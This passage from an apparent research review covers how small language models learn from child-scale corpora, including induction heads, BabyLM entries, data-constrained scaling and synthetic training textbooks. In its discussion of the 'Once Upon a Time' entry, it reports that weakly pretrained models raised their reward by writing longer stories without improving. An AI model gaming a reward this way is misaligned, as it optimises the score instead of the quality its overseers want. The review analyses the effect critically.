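*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) traces much of the broad ability to a particular attention pattern. The attention in each layer of a transformer has several parallel parts, called heads, and an induction head is one that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Suppose the text so far is "Mrs Plim fed the cat. Then Mrs", with one token per word:

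1. A head in an early layer copies into each token a record of the token before it. "Plim" now carries the information that it came after "Mrs".
2. At the final "Mrs", a head in a later layer looks for a token that came after "Mrs" and finds "Plim".
3. The later head copies "Plim" forward, which makes it more likely as the next token.

This works even if the name never occurred in training, because the rule is the same for any pair of tokens. It normally takes two layers, which is consistent with the finding that one-layer TinyStories models follow instructions poorly.

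A looser version of the rule matches tokens that are similar rather than identical, and this may support few-shot learning. If the prompt is "sea: mer, dog: chien, cat:", the head can attend to the words that followed the earlier colons, so the model predicts another French word. But the model must have learned the word "chat" in pretraining, because it can't copy it from the prompt.

The evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning is strongest for small models. When Olsson and colleagues switched off these heads in small models, in-context learning fell sharply, but their evidence for large models was mainly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tests larger models on invented token sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted the sequences no better than chance,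 and a model with 3 billion did much worse than before. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. However, a 2025 study by Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot learning relies on a different set of heads, so a model could have induction heads and still be unable to learn a task from examples.

### How much text the heads need

In 2025 the BabyLM organisers considered replacing their fine-tuning tests with prompts, which would have saved entrants a lot of computation. Charpentier and colleagues report that they kept fine-tuning because in-context learning was too weak in models trained on so little text. To explain this weakness, they cite Olsson and colleagues for an estimate that induction heads develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. BabyLM caps exposure at a billion words, or about 1.3 billion tokens, so on this estimate no entry would develop induction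 heads.

The finding about prompting stands, but the explanation is probably wrong. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) cites the same 2022 work for a range of 1 to 3 billion tokens, and other work for a figure as low as 64 million. Aoyama and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on a billion tokens of web text, varying how many passages the model read before each update of its parameters (B) and how many tokens each passage contained (C). The heads formed after roughly this many tokens, regardless of the model's size:

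tokens ≈ 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

The organisers' own GPT-2 baseline read 16 passages of 512 tokens per update, which gives:

574,000 × 5.7 × 10.7 ≈ 35 million tokens

That is less than a third of the way through its first pass over the 100-million-word corpus. Large models usually train on far more text per update. With 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens in each update, the formula gives about 800 million tokens, which helps explain why estimates based on large models are so much higher.

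Aoyama and colleagues did not test the formula on the BabyLM corpus or on repeated passes over the same text. They found that induction heads never formed when passages had 16 tokens or fewer, and were weaker when fewer passages contained repeated word pairs. A model trained on one short utterance at a time would therefore probably not develop them. But most BabyLM entries train on much longer passages, so they probably have induction heads and lack something else, such as the knowledge the tasks require.

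### Simplified web text

*Emergent Abilities in Reduced-Scale Generative Language Models* (Muckatira, Deshpande and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence on the other side. Muckatira and colleagues asked whether small models fail at new tasks because ordinary language is too complex for them. They filtered a large web corpus, keeping only passages whose words almost all came from a list of 21,036 found in speech to children. People wrote most of this text, so the method avoids TinyStories' dependence on a larger model.

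The best model had 165 million parameters. Without any training on the tasks, it averaged 64% on eight tests restricted to the same vocabulary. Pythia 1B, a model six times its size trained on ordinary text, averaged 62%. On the full versions of the tests, the smaller model scored 56%, where guessing would give 45%.

The small model's lead over Pythia comes entirely from two tests. In one, the model picks the likelier cause or effect of an event. In the other, RTE, it judges whether one sentence implies another. On the remaining six, the small model tied with Pythia or scored lower. Most of the lead comes from RTE, where the small model scored 79% and Pythia 50%, but the vocabulary filter may have left very few questions in that test. All eight models' RTE scores match multiples of one fourteenth, as they would if only 14 questions remained.

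The corpus was also far larger than a child's. The 165-million-parameter model trained on 22 billion tokens, or about 165 times a child's 100 million words. Muckatira and colleagues also trained smaller models on 2.1 billion tokens, still about 16 times a child's supply, and found that simplified text gave better results than the same amount of ordinary text. This suggests that simplifying the text helps, but it doesn't show whether a child-sized amount would be enough.

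The models also did not learn from examples in the prompt. The 165-million-parameter model averaged 62% on seven of the tests with no examples and 54% with four. Muckatira and colleagues concluded that few-shot learning probably needs larger models, and left instruction tuning to later work. BabyLM results since then provide no evidence that zero-shot abilities carry over to models trained on a corpus of 100 million words.

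### Instruction tuning in CLASS-IT

If a model can't work out a task from the prompt, developers can train it on requests and replies. Capone, Bondielli and Lenci (2025), in *CLASS-IT*, tried this within BabyLM's limits. They pretrained two models, with 100 and 140 million parameters, on about 91 million words of the BabyLM corpus for eight epochs. They then tuned them for ten epochs on two kinds of material:

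- Conversation. They split telephone calls between American adults into 38,802 pairs, each consisting of one speaker's turn and the other's reply. These came to about 1.3 million words.
- Questions and answers. Llama 3.2 3B, a much larger model from Meta, read Simple English Wikipedia articles and wrote three questions about each, with answers a young person could understand. Capone and colleagues used 8.7 million words of these.

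During tuning, the model received the whole pair but learned only from its errors in predicting the reply. Some versions were trained on one kind of material, some on a mix of both, and some on one kind and then the other.

Capone and colleagues then fine-tuned every version on the GLUE and SuperGLUE language-understanding tasks. On each task, at least one instruction-tuned version beat the model that had only been pretrained, but the differences were small and no version beat it on every task. Because each pretrained model had several tuned versions, the best of them would often beat it by chance. Averaged over the tasks, versions trained on both kinds of material did somewhat better than the pretrained model, most consistently when they trained on the two in sequence. Versions trained on only one kind did no better than the pretrained model.

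Instruction tuning made no consistent difference on the zero-shot tests, such as BLiMP and EWoK, although the tuned models had seen more text. Capone and colleagues suggest that tuning at this scale makes a model more specialised in answering but weakens its general grasp of language. CLASS-IT won BabyLM's 2025 human-likeness award in the Strict track, but instruction tuning doesn't seem to be the reason. The smaller models predicted human reading data best, and the version without instruction tuning did slightly better than the others.

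The Llama model's contribution is hard to measure. The facts in its answers came mostly from the articles, but Llama supplied the questions, the explanations and the patient tone. The version tuned only on human conversation did worst after fine-tuning, which may be because Llama's text was more useful or because there was nearly seven times as much of it.

### Familiar formats and unfamiliar requests

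None of these tests shows whether the CLASS-IT models could follow an instruction. Capone and colleagues say that they did not test conversation or text generation. A model tuned on questions and answers has learned the format, in which an answer follows a question, but it may still give wrong answers or fail to respond sensibly when asked for a list or a summary.

So far, there is evidence only that small models can follow instructions in formats they were trained on. The clearest example is TinyStories-Instruct, but every instruction in it was a request for a story, and the corpus was several times larger than a child's language input.

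Nobody has yet shown that a model trained on a child-scale corpus can handle an unfamiliar kind of request. An experiment could test this by tuning a model on several kinds of request, such as answering questions and continuing stories, and then giving it a kind left out of the tuning, such as listing the animals in a passage. If the model could list the animals, it would have learned something more general than a format. Running the experiment twice, once with requests and replies written by people and once with those written by a larger model, would also show how much the larger model contributes.

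### Learning from a teacher's feedback

Children also learn from how people respond to what they say. BabyLM's 2025 Interaction track let entrants imitate this with a larger "teacher" model, which could be one of three Llama models or any language model under a billion parameters. The teacher could correct or score the small model's writing, but its parameters and word probabilities had to stay hidden. The small model could read at most 100 million words, including the teacher's, and write at most another 100 million.

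The organisers' baseline was a GPT-2 model that learned from corrections by Llama 3.1 8B. In each of 20 rounds, GPT-2 continued a passage from the corpus after its first 256 tokens, and Llama revised the continuation to make it more grammatical, coherent and relevant. GPT-2 then trained on the corrected passages for seven epochs in the ordinary way and for two more with SimPO, which makes Llama's version more likely than GPT-2's own.

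The winning entry learned from scores instead. For *Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025), the researchers pretrained GPT-2 small on 90% of the BabyLM corpus for ten epochs. The model then wrote 331,200 stories, all from the same opening, which begins "Let me tell you a long, magical tale". Llama 3.1 8B gave each story up to three points each for readability, coherence and creativity. Reinforcement learning adjusted the model to increase this reward:

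reward = (points ÷ 9 + 0.4 × length ÷ 100) ÷ 1.4 − penalty

Length is limited to 100 tokens, and the penalty grows as the model moves further from its pretrained version. A story of 80 tokens with five points earns (0.56 + 0.32) ÷ 1.4 ≈ 0.63 before the penalty. About 28 extra tokens are worth as much as one extra point, so a model can do fairly well by writing longer stories. Models with little pretraining did this. The one pretrained on only 20 million words learned to write longer stories, but they hardly scored better.

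Mayer Martins and colleagues compared a model pretrained on 90 million words and then trained on feedback with one pretrained on 500 million words and given no feedback. They report that a million words of this interaction improved storytelling as much as 410 million more words of pretraining.

The comparison is less impressive than it sounds. Three scores for each of 331,200 stories come to 993,600, so the "million words" appear to be the teacher's scores. The model also generated 20 million words for the teacher to score, and the process took 20 hours on one graphics processor, at least twice the processor time of the entire pretraining. The same teacher used the same marking guide to train the model and to measure its improvement, and no human readers checked the results. Every story also had the same opening, so it is unclear whether the model would write better stories from other prompts.

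On BabyLM's own tests, the feedback raised the entity tracking score from 30.3% to 33.1%, lowered the average on fine-tuned tasks by 0.7 points, and left most other scores unchanged. The macro average was 37.6, compared with 37.3 for the baseline that learned from corrections and 36.2 for plain GPT-2 in the Strict track.

Another entry was trained only on dialogue between children and caregivers, and then with reinforcement learning. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reports that before that second stage, the model predicted realistic conversational turns better than an ordinary baseline and scored above chance on grammar. The version listed in the organisers' results had a macro average of only 28.5.

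The track received ten models from four participants. Choshen and colleagues say it was merged into the main tracks in 2026 because there were too few entries and none outperformed the models in Strict. The storytelling model did score higher than both award winners in Strict, but lower than BLaLM and well below the GPT-BERT baseline. Entrants may still use a teacher's feedback, and the organisers kept the SimPO model as a baseline.

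Feedback on stories is also quite different from the feedback children get, which often depends on whether the listener understood them. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues, 2025) proposes rewarding a model when it gets information across to a listener, who must then answer a question. Stöpler and colleagues suggest changes to the task that might let later experiments show a benefit for language learning.

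### Holding a conversation

Conversation is a harder test than storytelling because each reply must fit what the other speaker just said. In *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025) began by asking two models trained on 100 million words or fewer what they liked to do in summer. BabyLlama, an earlier BabyLM entry, repeated the question, then wrote that winter was about to begin and that the months were "hotter and colder". The other model, with 125 million parameters, asked what the matter was, then produced what reads like a quarrel from a film. Most of the sentences were grammatical, but neither model answered the question.

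Salhan and colleagues developed ContingentChat to improve a small model's replies in conversation. The small model reads part of a telephone conversation and writes the next turn, and Llama 3.1 8B writes a better one. The small model is then trained to prefer Llama's version, over five rounds with different conversations. Of the two training methods the researchers compared, the one that kept the small model closer to Llama's replies worked slightly better. A separate experiment used another teacher model that gradually made its language harder, as a caregiver might, but this added little.

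The best model's score on automatic measures of cohesion rose from 0.43 to 0.50 after training. These measures count features such as shared words and repeated verb tenses, and their designers intended them for written text. Human judges assessed ten eight-turn conversations between the small models and Llama. They found the best models' replies grammatical and cohesive, but not concise, appropriate or coherent, and they criticized the word choice.

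Llama's side of the conversations received almost the same marks as the small models' side. Llama can normally hold a conversation, so the judges may have been strict, or it may be impossible to stay coherent for long with a partner that makes no sense. Either way, the test can't show exactly how much worse the small models were. Another limitation is that all the replies in the main experiment came from one teacher. Salhan and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned Llama's style more than how to respond.

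More pretraining text seems to help, at least up to a point. In early experiments, models trained on fewer than 100 million words often repeated themselves or became incoherent during this kind of training, even when they had competitive BabyLM scores. (Some models also produced toxic replies, which made long exchanges harder to sustain.)

### Recognising a good reply

A model that can't write a suitable reply might still recognise one. *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (Askari, Zarrieß and colleagues, 2025) tests this with rules of conversation described by the philosopher Paul Grice, such as being truthful and relevant. Each item has a question and two grammatical replies, one of which breaks a rule. For example, if the question is how you prefer your tea, "With milk" is a helpful reply and "In a cup" is not. Scoring works as in BLiMP, except that the researchers adjust the probabilities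 for length.

Askari and colleagues started from 25 items that psychologists had written for children in the 1990s. They used GPT-4 to generate more, then checked and edited them to make a set of 2,250. They tested OLMo-1B, a billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens, and four BabyLM baselines trained on 100 million words. The scores for children come from the original study.

| Rule | Models trained on 100 million words (mean of four) | OLMo-1B | Children aged about 6 to 7 |
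|---|---|---|---|
| Give enough information | 58% | 76% | 58% |
| Leave out needless detail | 59% | 83% | 78% |
| Be truthful | 74% | 83% | 100% |
| Be relevant | 70% | 84% | 100% |
| Be polite | 64% | 67% | 93% |
| Overall | 65% | 79% | 86% |

The best of the four small models, GPT-2, scored 70% overall, 16 points below the children. The gap was widest on relevance and politeness. The small models did as well as the children on giving enough information, but both were close to guessing.

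The comparison with children is rough. Only eight children took part. They heard puppets perform the original 25 conversations and pointed out the puppet that gave the silly answer. The models were tested on far more items and had no explicit task. Their probabilities also depend on how common a phrase is, so "in a cup" may score higher simply because it occurs often. But a 30-point gap on relevance is too large to attribute confidently to these differences.

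The same four designs improved modestly with more text, averaging 58% after training on 10 million words and 65% after 100 million. Most of the gain was on the two rules about how much to say. Askari and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which GPT-4 matched people at working out what speakers in Chinese dialogues had implied. A model can therefore learn this kind of skill without a child's social experience, but GPT-4 learned from vastly more text and was also trained extensively on how to respond to people.

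## Getting more out of 100 million words with more computation

Models trained on child-scale corpora may do badly because they have too little text, or because ordinary training makes poor use of it. BabyLM can't fully separate these explanations because it limits entrants to ten passes through their training text. Other researchers have dropped that limit to see how good a model can get on a fixed amount of text with unlimited computation. They train on ordinary web pages, with no simplified language or topics chosen for children, so their results only concern the quantity of text.

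These studies mostly measure progress by validation loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct next token in text it did not train on. Lower loss is better. At a loss of 3.75, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 2.4%, and at 3.0, about 5%. Losses on different corpora are not directly comparable.

### What a repeated word is worth

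Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, proposed the best-known formula for the value of repeated text. They trained more than 400 models, some for as many as 1,500 passes, and fitted this law:

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R ÷ R\*))

U is the amount of unique text, and R is the number of times the model repeats it after the first pass. D′, the effective data, is the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. The constant R\* sets how quickly repeats lose value. The formula approximates the assumption that each pass is worth a fixed fraction of the one before, about 94% at the fitted R\* of 15.39.

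For 100 million words read ten times, R is 9:

D′ = 100 million × [1 + 15.39 × (1 − e^(−9 ÷ 15.39))]

D′ = 100 million × (1 + 15.39 × 0.443) ≈ 780 million words

With endless repetition the exponential term vanishes, and D′ approaches U × (1 + R\*), or about 1.64 billion words. Ten passes get most of the way there in terms of loss. In the full law, one part of the loss depends on the effective data:

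data term = 1,488 ÷ D′^0.353

For 100 million tokens, this term is about 2.2 after one pass, 1.1 after ten and 0.8 in the limit.

The constant is less certain than its decimal places suggest. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted it together with a second constant, for the declining value of extra parameters. When they modelled only the declining value of repeated data, R\* was 2.9 and the fit was somewhat worse. With that value, ten passes are worth 3.8 times the unique text instead of 7.8. They also excluded runs in which extra passes or parameters had made the model worse, because the formula cannot represent overfitting, in which a model trained too many times on the same text starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting new text.

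Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, avoided the formula by comparing each repeated run with runs on fresh text. A second pass was worth 87 to 102% of fresh text. The repeats fell to half the value of fresh text, on average, after this many passes:

critical number of passes ≈ 2.7 × (training tokens ÷ parameters)^0.24

Counting repeats, ten passes over 100 million words come to about 1.3 billion training tokens, or 13 per parameter for a model with 100 million parameters. At that ratio the critical number is about five, so the nine repeats are worth less than half their length in new text, and the whole run less than 550 million new words. About a quarter of the repeated runs that had a suitable comparison ended up worse than a single pass over the same text.

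However, Chai and Xiong used the same training recipe throughout. If overfitting is the problem, a recipe that reduces it could make the later passes more useful.

### Stronger regularisation, more models

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) looked for such a recipe in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They trained on about 200 million tokens (150 million words) of web text and began with the usual approach of adding passes and parameters, which soon failed. Even with the number of passes tuned for each model size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

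The first remedy was weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. Patterns that recur throughout the text keep pushing the parameters back up, while the memory of a single sentence tends to fade. Weight decay is a form of regularisation, the general term for methods that discourage memorisation. The standard setting is 0.1, but the largest models here did best at 3.2, about 30 times higher. When weight decay, learning rate and number of passes were tuned together, bigger models once again did better than smaller ones.

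The second remedy was ensembling. Kim and colleagues trained several models on the same text, each with its own random starting values and order of passages, and averaged their predictions. Each model makes some mistakes that the others don't, so averaging reduces them. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

Kim and colleagues expressed the improvements as data savings, meaning how many times more text the usual recipe would need to reach the same loss:

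| Recipe, on 200 million tokens | Data saving | Equivalent tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One model with 1.4 billion parameters | 2.09× | 420 million |
| One model, extrapolated to unlimited size | 2.29× | 460 million |
| Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each | 3.75× | 750 million |
| Unlimited models of unlimited size, extrapolated | 5.17× | 1.03 billion |

The first and third rows come from models that Kim and colleagues trained. The other two depend on fitted curves, and the curves for the last row were fitted to the limits of other curves. Kim and colleagues advise treating these limits as rough estimates.

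An ensemble takes a lot of computation to use because every member has to process every prompt. Distillation reduces this computation by training one small model, the student, to imitate the ensemble. Kim and colleagues had eight models with 300 million parameters each generate text without a prompt, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of this text and the original corpus. The student had a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best ordinarily trained single model of its size. The student kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over that single model.

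Unlike in TinyStories, the models that wrote the extra text had seen only the same 200 million tokens, so no knowledge came from a larger corpus. A single model can even generate training text for a new model of its own size. In one such test, the original model had a loss of 3.71. The new model reached 3.44 when it trained on both the real and generated text, but 4.07 when it trained on generated text alone.

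### The NanoGPT Slowrun

In 2026 the research company Q Labs started a public competition on this problem, the NanoGPT Slowrun. Entrants train on 100 million tokens (about 75 million words) of FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, with no limit on time or computation, and the lowest validation loss wins. In March, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported a tenfold data saving from an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total.

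Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, raised this to 12.9 in June. Their method produces many models more cheaply than training each from scratch:

1. During training, the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, repeatedly falls from a high value to a low one. Each cycle lasts two passes, and the program saves a copy of the model at the end. The jump back to a high rate pushes the model toward a different solution.
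2. After the first eight cycles, the model learns partly from the text and partly from the probabilities of the previous copy.
3. A small sample of separate text determines how much weight each copy gets in the final average. Some copies that are mediocre on their own get a large weight because they correct the others' mistakes.

This approach reached a loss of 3.003 with 256 passes in total, compared with 3.048 for eight separately trained models given the same number of passes. The largest run used 960 passes, spread over five starting points, and reached 2.987.

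The headline figure is large partly because the reference recipe is weak on small corpora. Its loss on 100 million tokens is 4.73. A single model from Mandal and colleagues, trained normally, scored 3.80 after one pass over the same amount of text and 3.37 after four. Under the competition's conversion, those runs already count as savings of 2.3 and 4 times. The many extra passes and copies contribute roughly another factor of three.

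*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, October 2026) explains that more computation had often made results worse because earlier recipes kept the same weight decay for every run. Baron and colleagues tuned weight decay at 110 combinations of corpus size, model size and number of passes over the text. Their fitted formula raises it by about 58% when the number of passes doubles and by about 32% when the model size doubles, and lowers it by about 45% when the amount of unique text doubles.

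They also added a term for ensembles to a scaling law that Lovelace and colleagues had published earlier in 2026, which already had a term for overfitting. In words, the extended law is:

loss = minimum + small-model term + exposure term + overfitting term − ensemble gain

The overfitting term grows with model size and the number of passes over the text, and shrinks with more unique text. The ensemble gain depends on the number of models, M, through the factor (1 − 1 ÷ M)^μ. If μ is 1, two models give half the possible gain and four give three quarters. On 100 million tokens, the earlier recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10^19 arithmetic operations, after which its loss rose. The new recipe's loss went below 3.20 at 10^20 operations and was still falling. As a rule of thumb, Baron and colleagues recommend adding a second model starting at about 2 × 10^19 operations and a third at about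 8 × 10^19.

### Why diffusion models gain from repetition

Diffusion language models learn by filling in hidden tokens, and the hidden tokens change on every pass. A ten-token sentence has 1,023 possible sets of hidden tokens, so the model rarely gets the same prediction task twice. A model that predicts the next token gets the same tasks from that sentence on every pass, which makes memorisation easier. But many of the diffusion model's tasks are hard, so it needs more passes to learn from them.

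*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) used Muennighoff and colleagues' framework to compare diffusion models with autoregressive (next-token) models. The diffusion models made better use of repeated text and overtook the next-token models once they had enough computation. BabyLM's diffusion entry was limited to ten passes, which may be why it scored below GPT-BERT on language tasks.

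*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the gain to token dropout, the random removal of tokens from the input, rather than to diffusion itself. In its experiments, next-token models with dropout and weight decay used their data as efficiently as diffusion models, or more so. Kim and colleagues' results make this view more plausible. Their best settings for weight decay were far above the usual one, so comparing diffusion with a conventionally trained next-token model would overstate diffusion's advantage. Diffusion is still one way to get good results from many passes over the data, but probably not the only way.

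### Grammar levels off before knowledge

A lower loss doesn't show which abilities improved. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) compared RoBERTa models trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, along with the original RoBERTa, trained on 30 billion. It evaluated them with BLiMP, fine-tuning on SuperGLUE, and probes, which test whether a simple classifier can identify features such as parts of speech from a model's internal representations.

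Models learned most of the grammatical and semantic features well from between 10 and 100 million words. Commonsense knowledge and performance on the SuperGLUE tasks required far more text and kept improving into the billions of words. *How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?* (2021) used the same small models and found a similar split. Models trained on less text did as well as or better than models trained on more on three of six sets of syntax tests, but more text generally helped on practical tasks.

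The Slowrun's reference models give a more recent set of learning curves, on three multiple-choice tests. ARC-Easy has school science questions, and PIQA asks which of two ways of doing an everyday task would work. SciQ also covers science, but the standard prompt includes a supporting passage, so it is partly a reading test. None of the models in this table had any training on the tests:

| Model and training text | ARC-Easy | PIQA | SciQ |
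|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Reference, 100 million tokens | 30.3% | 55.9% | 29.8% |
| Reference, 400 million tokens | 42.9% | 64.3% | 70.7% |
| Reference, 1 billion tokens | 48.3% | 67.2% | 77.4% |
| Reference, 2 billion tokens | 52.6% | 69.2% | 80.9% |
| Mandal and colleagues, largest run, 100 million tokens | 49.5% | 67.7% | 80.8% |
| Kim and colleagues, five models, 200 million tokens | 49.7% | 66.4% | 77.1% |

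All three curves keep rising well past 100 million tokens. But the last two rows show that a better training recipe can also get much more out of a small corpus. On 100 million tokens, the SciQ score rose from near chance to 81%.

The largest run's average score on the three tests equals that of the reference model trained on 1.6 billion tokens, which is 16 times as much data. This ratio is imprecise because the reference scores rise slowly at that point. If the average score were one percentage point lower or higher, about the standard error of a single test, the ratio would be 13 or 19. More computation also didn't help on every test. On PIQA, the run with 960 passes scored slightly below the one with 256.

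### How much of the gap this closes

With a 12.9-fold data saving, 100 million tokens are equivalent to 1.29 billion tokens, or about 970 million words. If the same saving held for 100 million words, they would be equivalent to about 1.3 billion words. The 16-fold saving measured on tasks would make them equivalent to 1.6 billion words.

Modern corpora are still much larger. FineWeb has 18.5 trillion tokens, according to *Repetition Mismatch* (2026), which is about 14,000 times the 1.29 billion that the Slowrun's best result is equivalent to. Even small models built on a tight budget use far more text. *Puro-2B* (Chen, 2026) describes a family of models with about 2 billion parameters, the best of which cost less than $6,900 in computation. They trained on up to 1.4 trillion tokens, around 1,100 times the Slowrun's equivalent. Heavy computation has therefore closed a little over one of the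 five orders of magnitude between a child's input and a large model's.

In *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026) suggest that much larger networks could learn more from the same text. If each synapse counts as a parameter, a person has about 500,000 parameters for every token heard or read, whereas language models are usually trained on 20 tokens per parameter. This is a conjecture, and a synapse may not be equivalent to a parameter. Baron and colleagues have tested their scaling law only up to 12 times the computation used to fit it, and their proposal extrapolates it much further.

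### Lower loss and useful work

The models trained from scratch on these small corpora are better at multiple-choice questions, but they are still far from generally useful. The best get about half of ARC-Easy's school science questions wrong. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Mandal and colleagues tested whether such models could follow an unfamiliar instruction or hold a conversation, where the BabyLM models were weakest.

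The evidence of practical value is better when the same methods are applied to a model already trained on a large general corpus. Kim and colleagues took Llama 3.2 3B, which had been trained on trillions of tokens, and trained it further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models, each trained for four passes over that text, solved 53% of the word problems in the GSM8K test. A single model trained on 73 billion tokens of the same kind of text solved 49.5%, and the original Llama solved 28%. The methods greatly reduced the amount of specialised text needed, but they relied on the huge general corpus used to train the original model.

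Small corpora are better suited to narrow scientific tasks. In *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining*, Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues (2026) applied similar methods to molecules, DNA and crystal structures written as sequences of characters. On all eight tasks in MoleculeNet, a set of tests on molecular properties, their fine-tuned molecule model outperformed one trained on about 350 times as much data. Such a model can be useful without general knowledge or the ability to converse, because each task has labelled examples and a fixed kind of answer.

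## Reasoning learned from small synthetic textbooks and exercises

People rarely write down every step of their reasoning, so a small sample of ordinary text gives a model few complete examples to learn from. Several groups have instead had larger models write textbooks and exercises for small models to train on. Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, did this for programming with their model phi-1. Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *TinyGSM*, did it for arithmetic word problems. The strongest recent successor is SYNTH, a general-purpose corpus from the French company Pleias, which *It's All Training* (2026) describes in detail.

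All three corpora are much larger than a child's input, but two arithmetic projects from 2026 are not:

| Training text | Model parameters | Unique text | Multiple of 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1, code and code textbooks | 1.3 billion | 7 billion tokens | about 50 |
| TinyGSM, word problems | 125 million to 1.3 billion | 1.8 billion tokens | about 14 |
| SYNTH, general exercises | 56 million to 13 billion | 41 billion words | about 410 |
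| Arithmetic lessons in Indonesian | 86 million | at most 115 million tokens | less than 1 |
| Wikipedia, then written-out sums | 49 million | 51 million tokens | about 0.4 |

The SYNTH figure is a word count given in a copy of the dataset's description on AlphaNeural. The other figures are converted from token counts at three quarters of a word per token, which is only a rough guide for code and arithmetic.

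### phi-1 and its exercises

Gunasekar and colleagues wanted a small model that could write short Python functions. They argued that ordinary code is poor teaching material, because much of it depends on other files or does nothing except set options. Their corpus had three parts:

1. Filtered code, about 6 billion tokens. GPT-4 rated some 100,000 samples for their value to a beginner. A simple classifier learned from these ratings and selected the best of 35 billion tokens of public code.
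2. Textbooks, under a billion tokens. GPT-3.5 wrote them, with prompts that varied the topic and the intended reader.
3. Exercises, about 180 million tokens. GPT-3.5 wrote roughly 880,000 descriptions of functions, each with a solution.

The model was trained for about eight passes over the first two parts and then fine-tuned on the exercises. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, it solved 50.6% of the problems on the first attempt. GPT-3.5 scored 47%, and StarCoder, which has 15.5 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, scored 34%.

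Most of the gain came from the exercises. Before training on them, phi-1 scored 29%. In a 350-million-parameter version, filtering the code raised the score from 12% to 18%, adding the textbooks raised it to 20%, and adding the exercises raised it to 45%. The exercises contain around 135 million words, which is close to child-scale, but the model had already processed 50 billion tokens before seeing them. Fine-tuning on the exercises also improved the model's use of code libraries that never appear in them, so they probably helped it use what it had already learned.

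phi-1 did badly outside the style of its textbooks. It wrote only Python, knew little about less common libraries, and got much worse when a request contained grammatical mistakes.

### One word problem, step by step

TinyGSM targets GSM8K, a set of about 8,800 school word problems that take 2 to 11 steps to solve. GPT-3.5 wrote 12.3 million variations on GSM8K's training problems, each with a short Python program as its solution. Liu and colleagues removed programs that would not run, but could not check whether the rest were correct.

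Here is an invented problem of the same kind. Mia buys 3 boxes of 24 pencils, gives away 17 pencils, and shares the rest equally among 5 friends. How many does each friend get? The small model should write something like this:

```
boxes = 3
pencils_per_box = 24
given_away = 17
friends = 5
total = boxes * pencils_per_box
remaining = total - given_away
result = remaining // friends
```

The model has to find the four numbers, work out what each one refers to, and choose the right operations in the right order. The Python interpreter, the program that runs the code, calculates 3 × 24 = 72, then 55, then 11, so the model doesn't have to do the arithmetic.

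The interpreter doesn't check whether the program fits the story. If the model divided before subtracting, the code would still run but return a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues print one failed attempt in which the program adds miles to gallons.

They therefore trained a second model, called a verifier, to spot bad programs. The first model attempted each of GSM8K's 7,473 training problems 48 times, and the verifier learned to predict which attempts gave the right answer. On the test, the first model wrote 48 programs per problem and the verifier picked one.

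| Size of each model | TinyGSM only | General pretraining first | With pretraining and verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 53.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| 350 million | 55.5% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| 1.3 billion | 57.3% | 68.2% | 81.5% |

GPT-3.5, which wrote the training problems, scored 77.4%. The verifier made it possible to beat that score because the attempts usually included a correct program. An earlier version of the largest model solved 94% of the problems at least once in 32 tries.

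The first column of scores matters most here because those models trained only on TinyGSM. The pretrained models started from versions of phi-1.5. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) gives the size of phi-1.5's corpus as about 27 billion tokens, or 200 times a child's 100 million words. Without that pretraining, a model about the size of GPT-2 small solved more than half the problems. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 solved 57%, although it had to do its own arithmetic.

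One weakness of the format is that Python calculates forwards, so the models did worse on problems that require solving an equation. In one training example, subtracting eight from Kim's number of markers and multiplying by four gives her 60 crayons. To find the number of markers, the program has to reverse those steps and compute 60 ÷ 4 + 8. Researchers still use TinyGSM to test new model designs, for example in *Recursive Scaling in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026).

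### The contamination dispute

There are two reasons to distrust these scores. GPT-3.5's training data may have included the test problems, and the model may have reproduced some of them in the exercises. Even if it didn't, the exercises may resemble the test so closely that a high score reflects practice on one narrow type of problem. The second concern applies to TinyGSM because all its problems were designed to imitate GSM8K's.

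Liu and colleagues found that 22 of 11 million training questions shared a sequence of 13 words with a test question, ignoring numbers and punctuation. Some of these matches were only stock phrases about splitting money equally. About 38,000 questions shared eight words in a row with a test question. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this search misses paraphrases. Their largest model also solved 75.6% of SVAMP, a separate set of word problems designed to confuse models, which is some evidence against pure memorisation.

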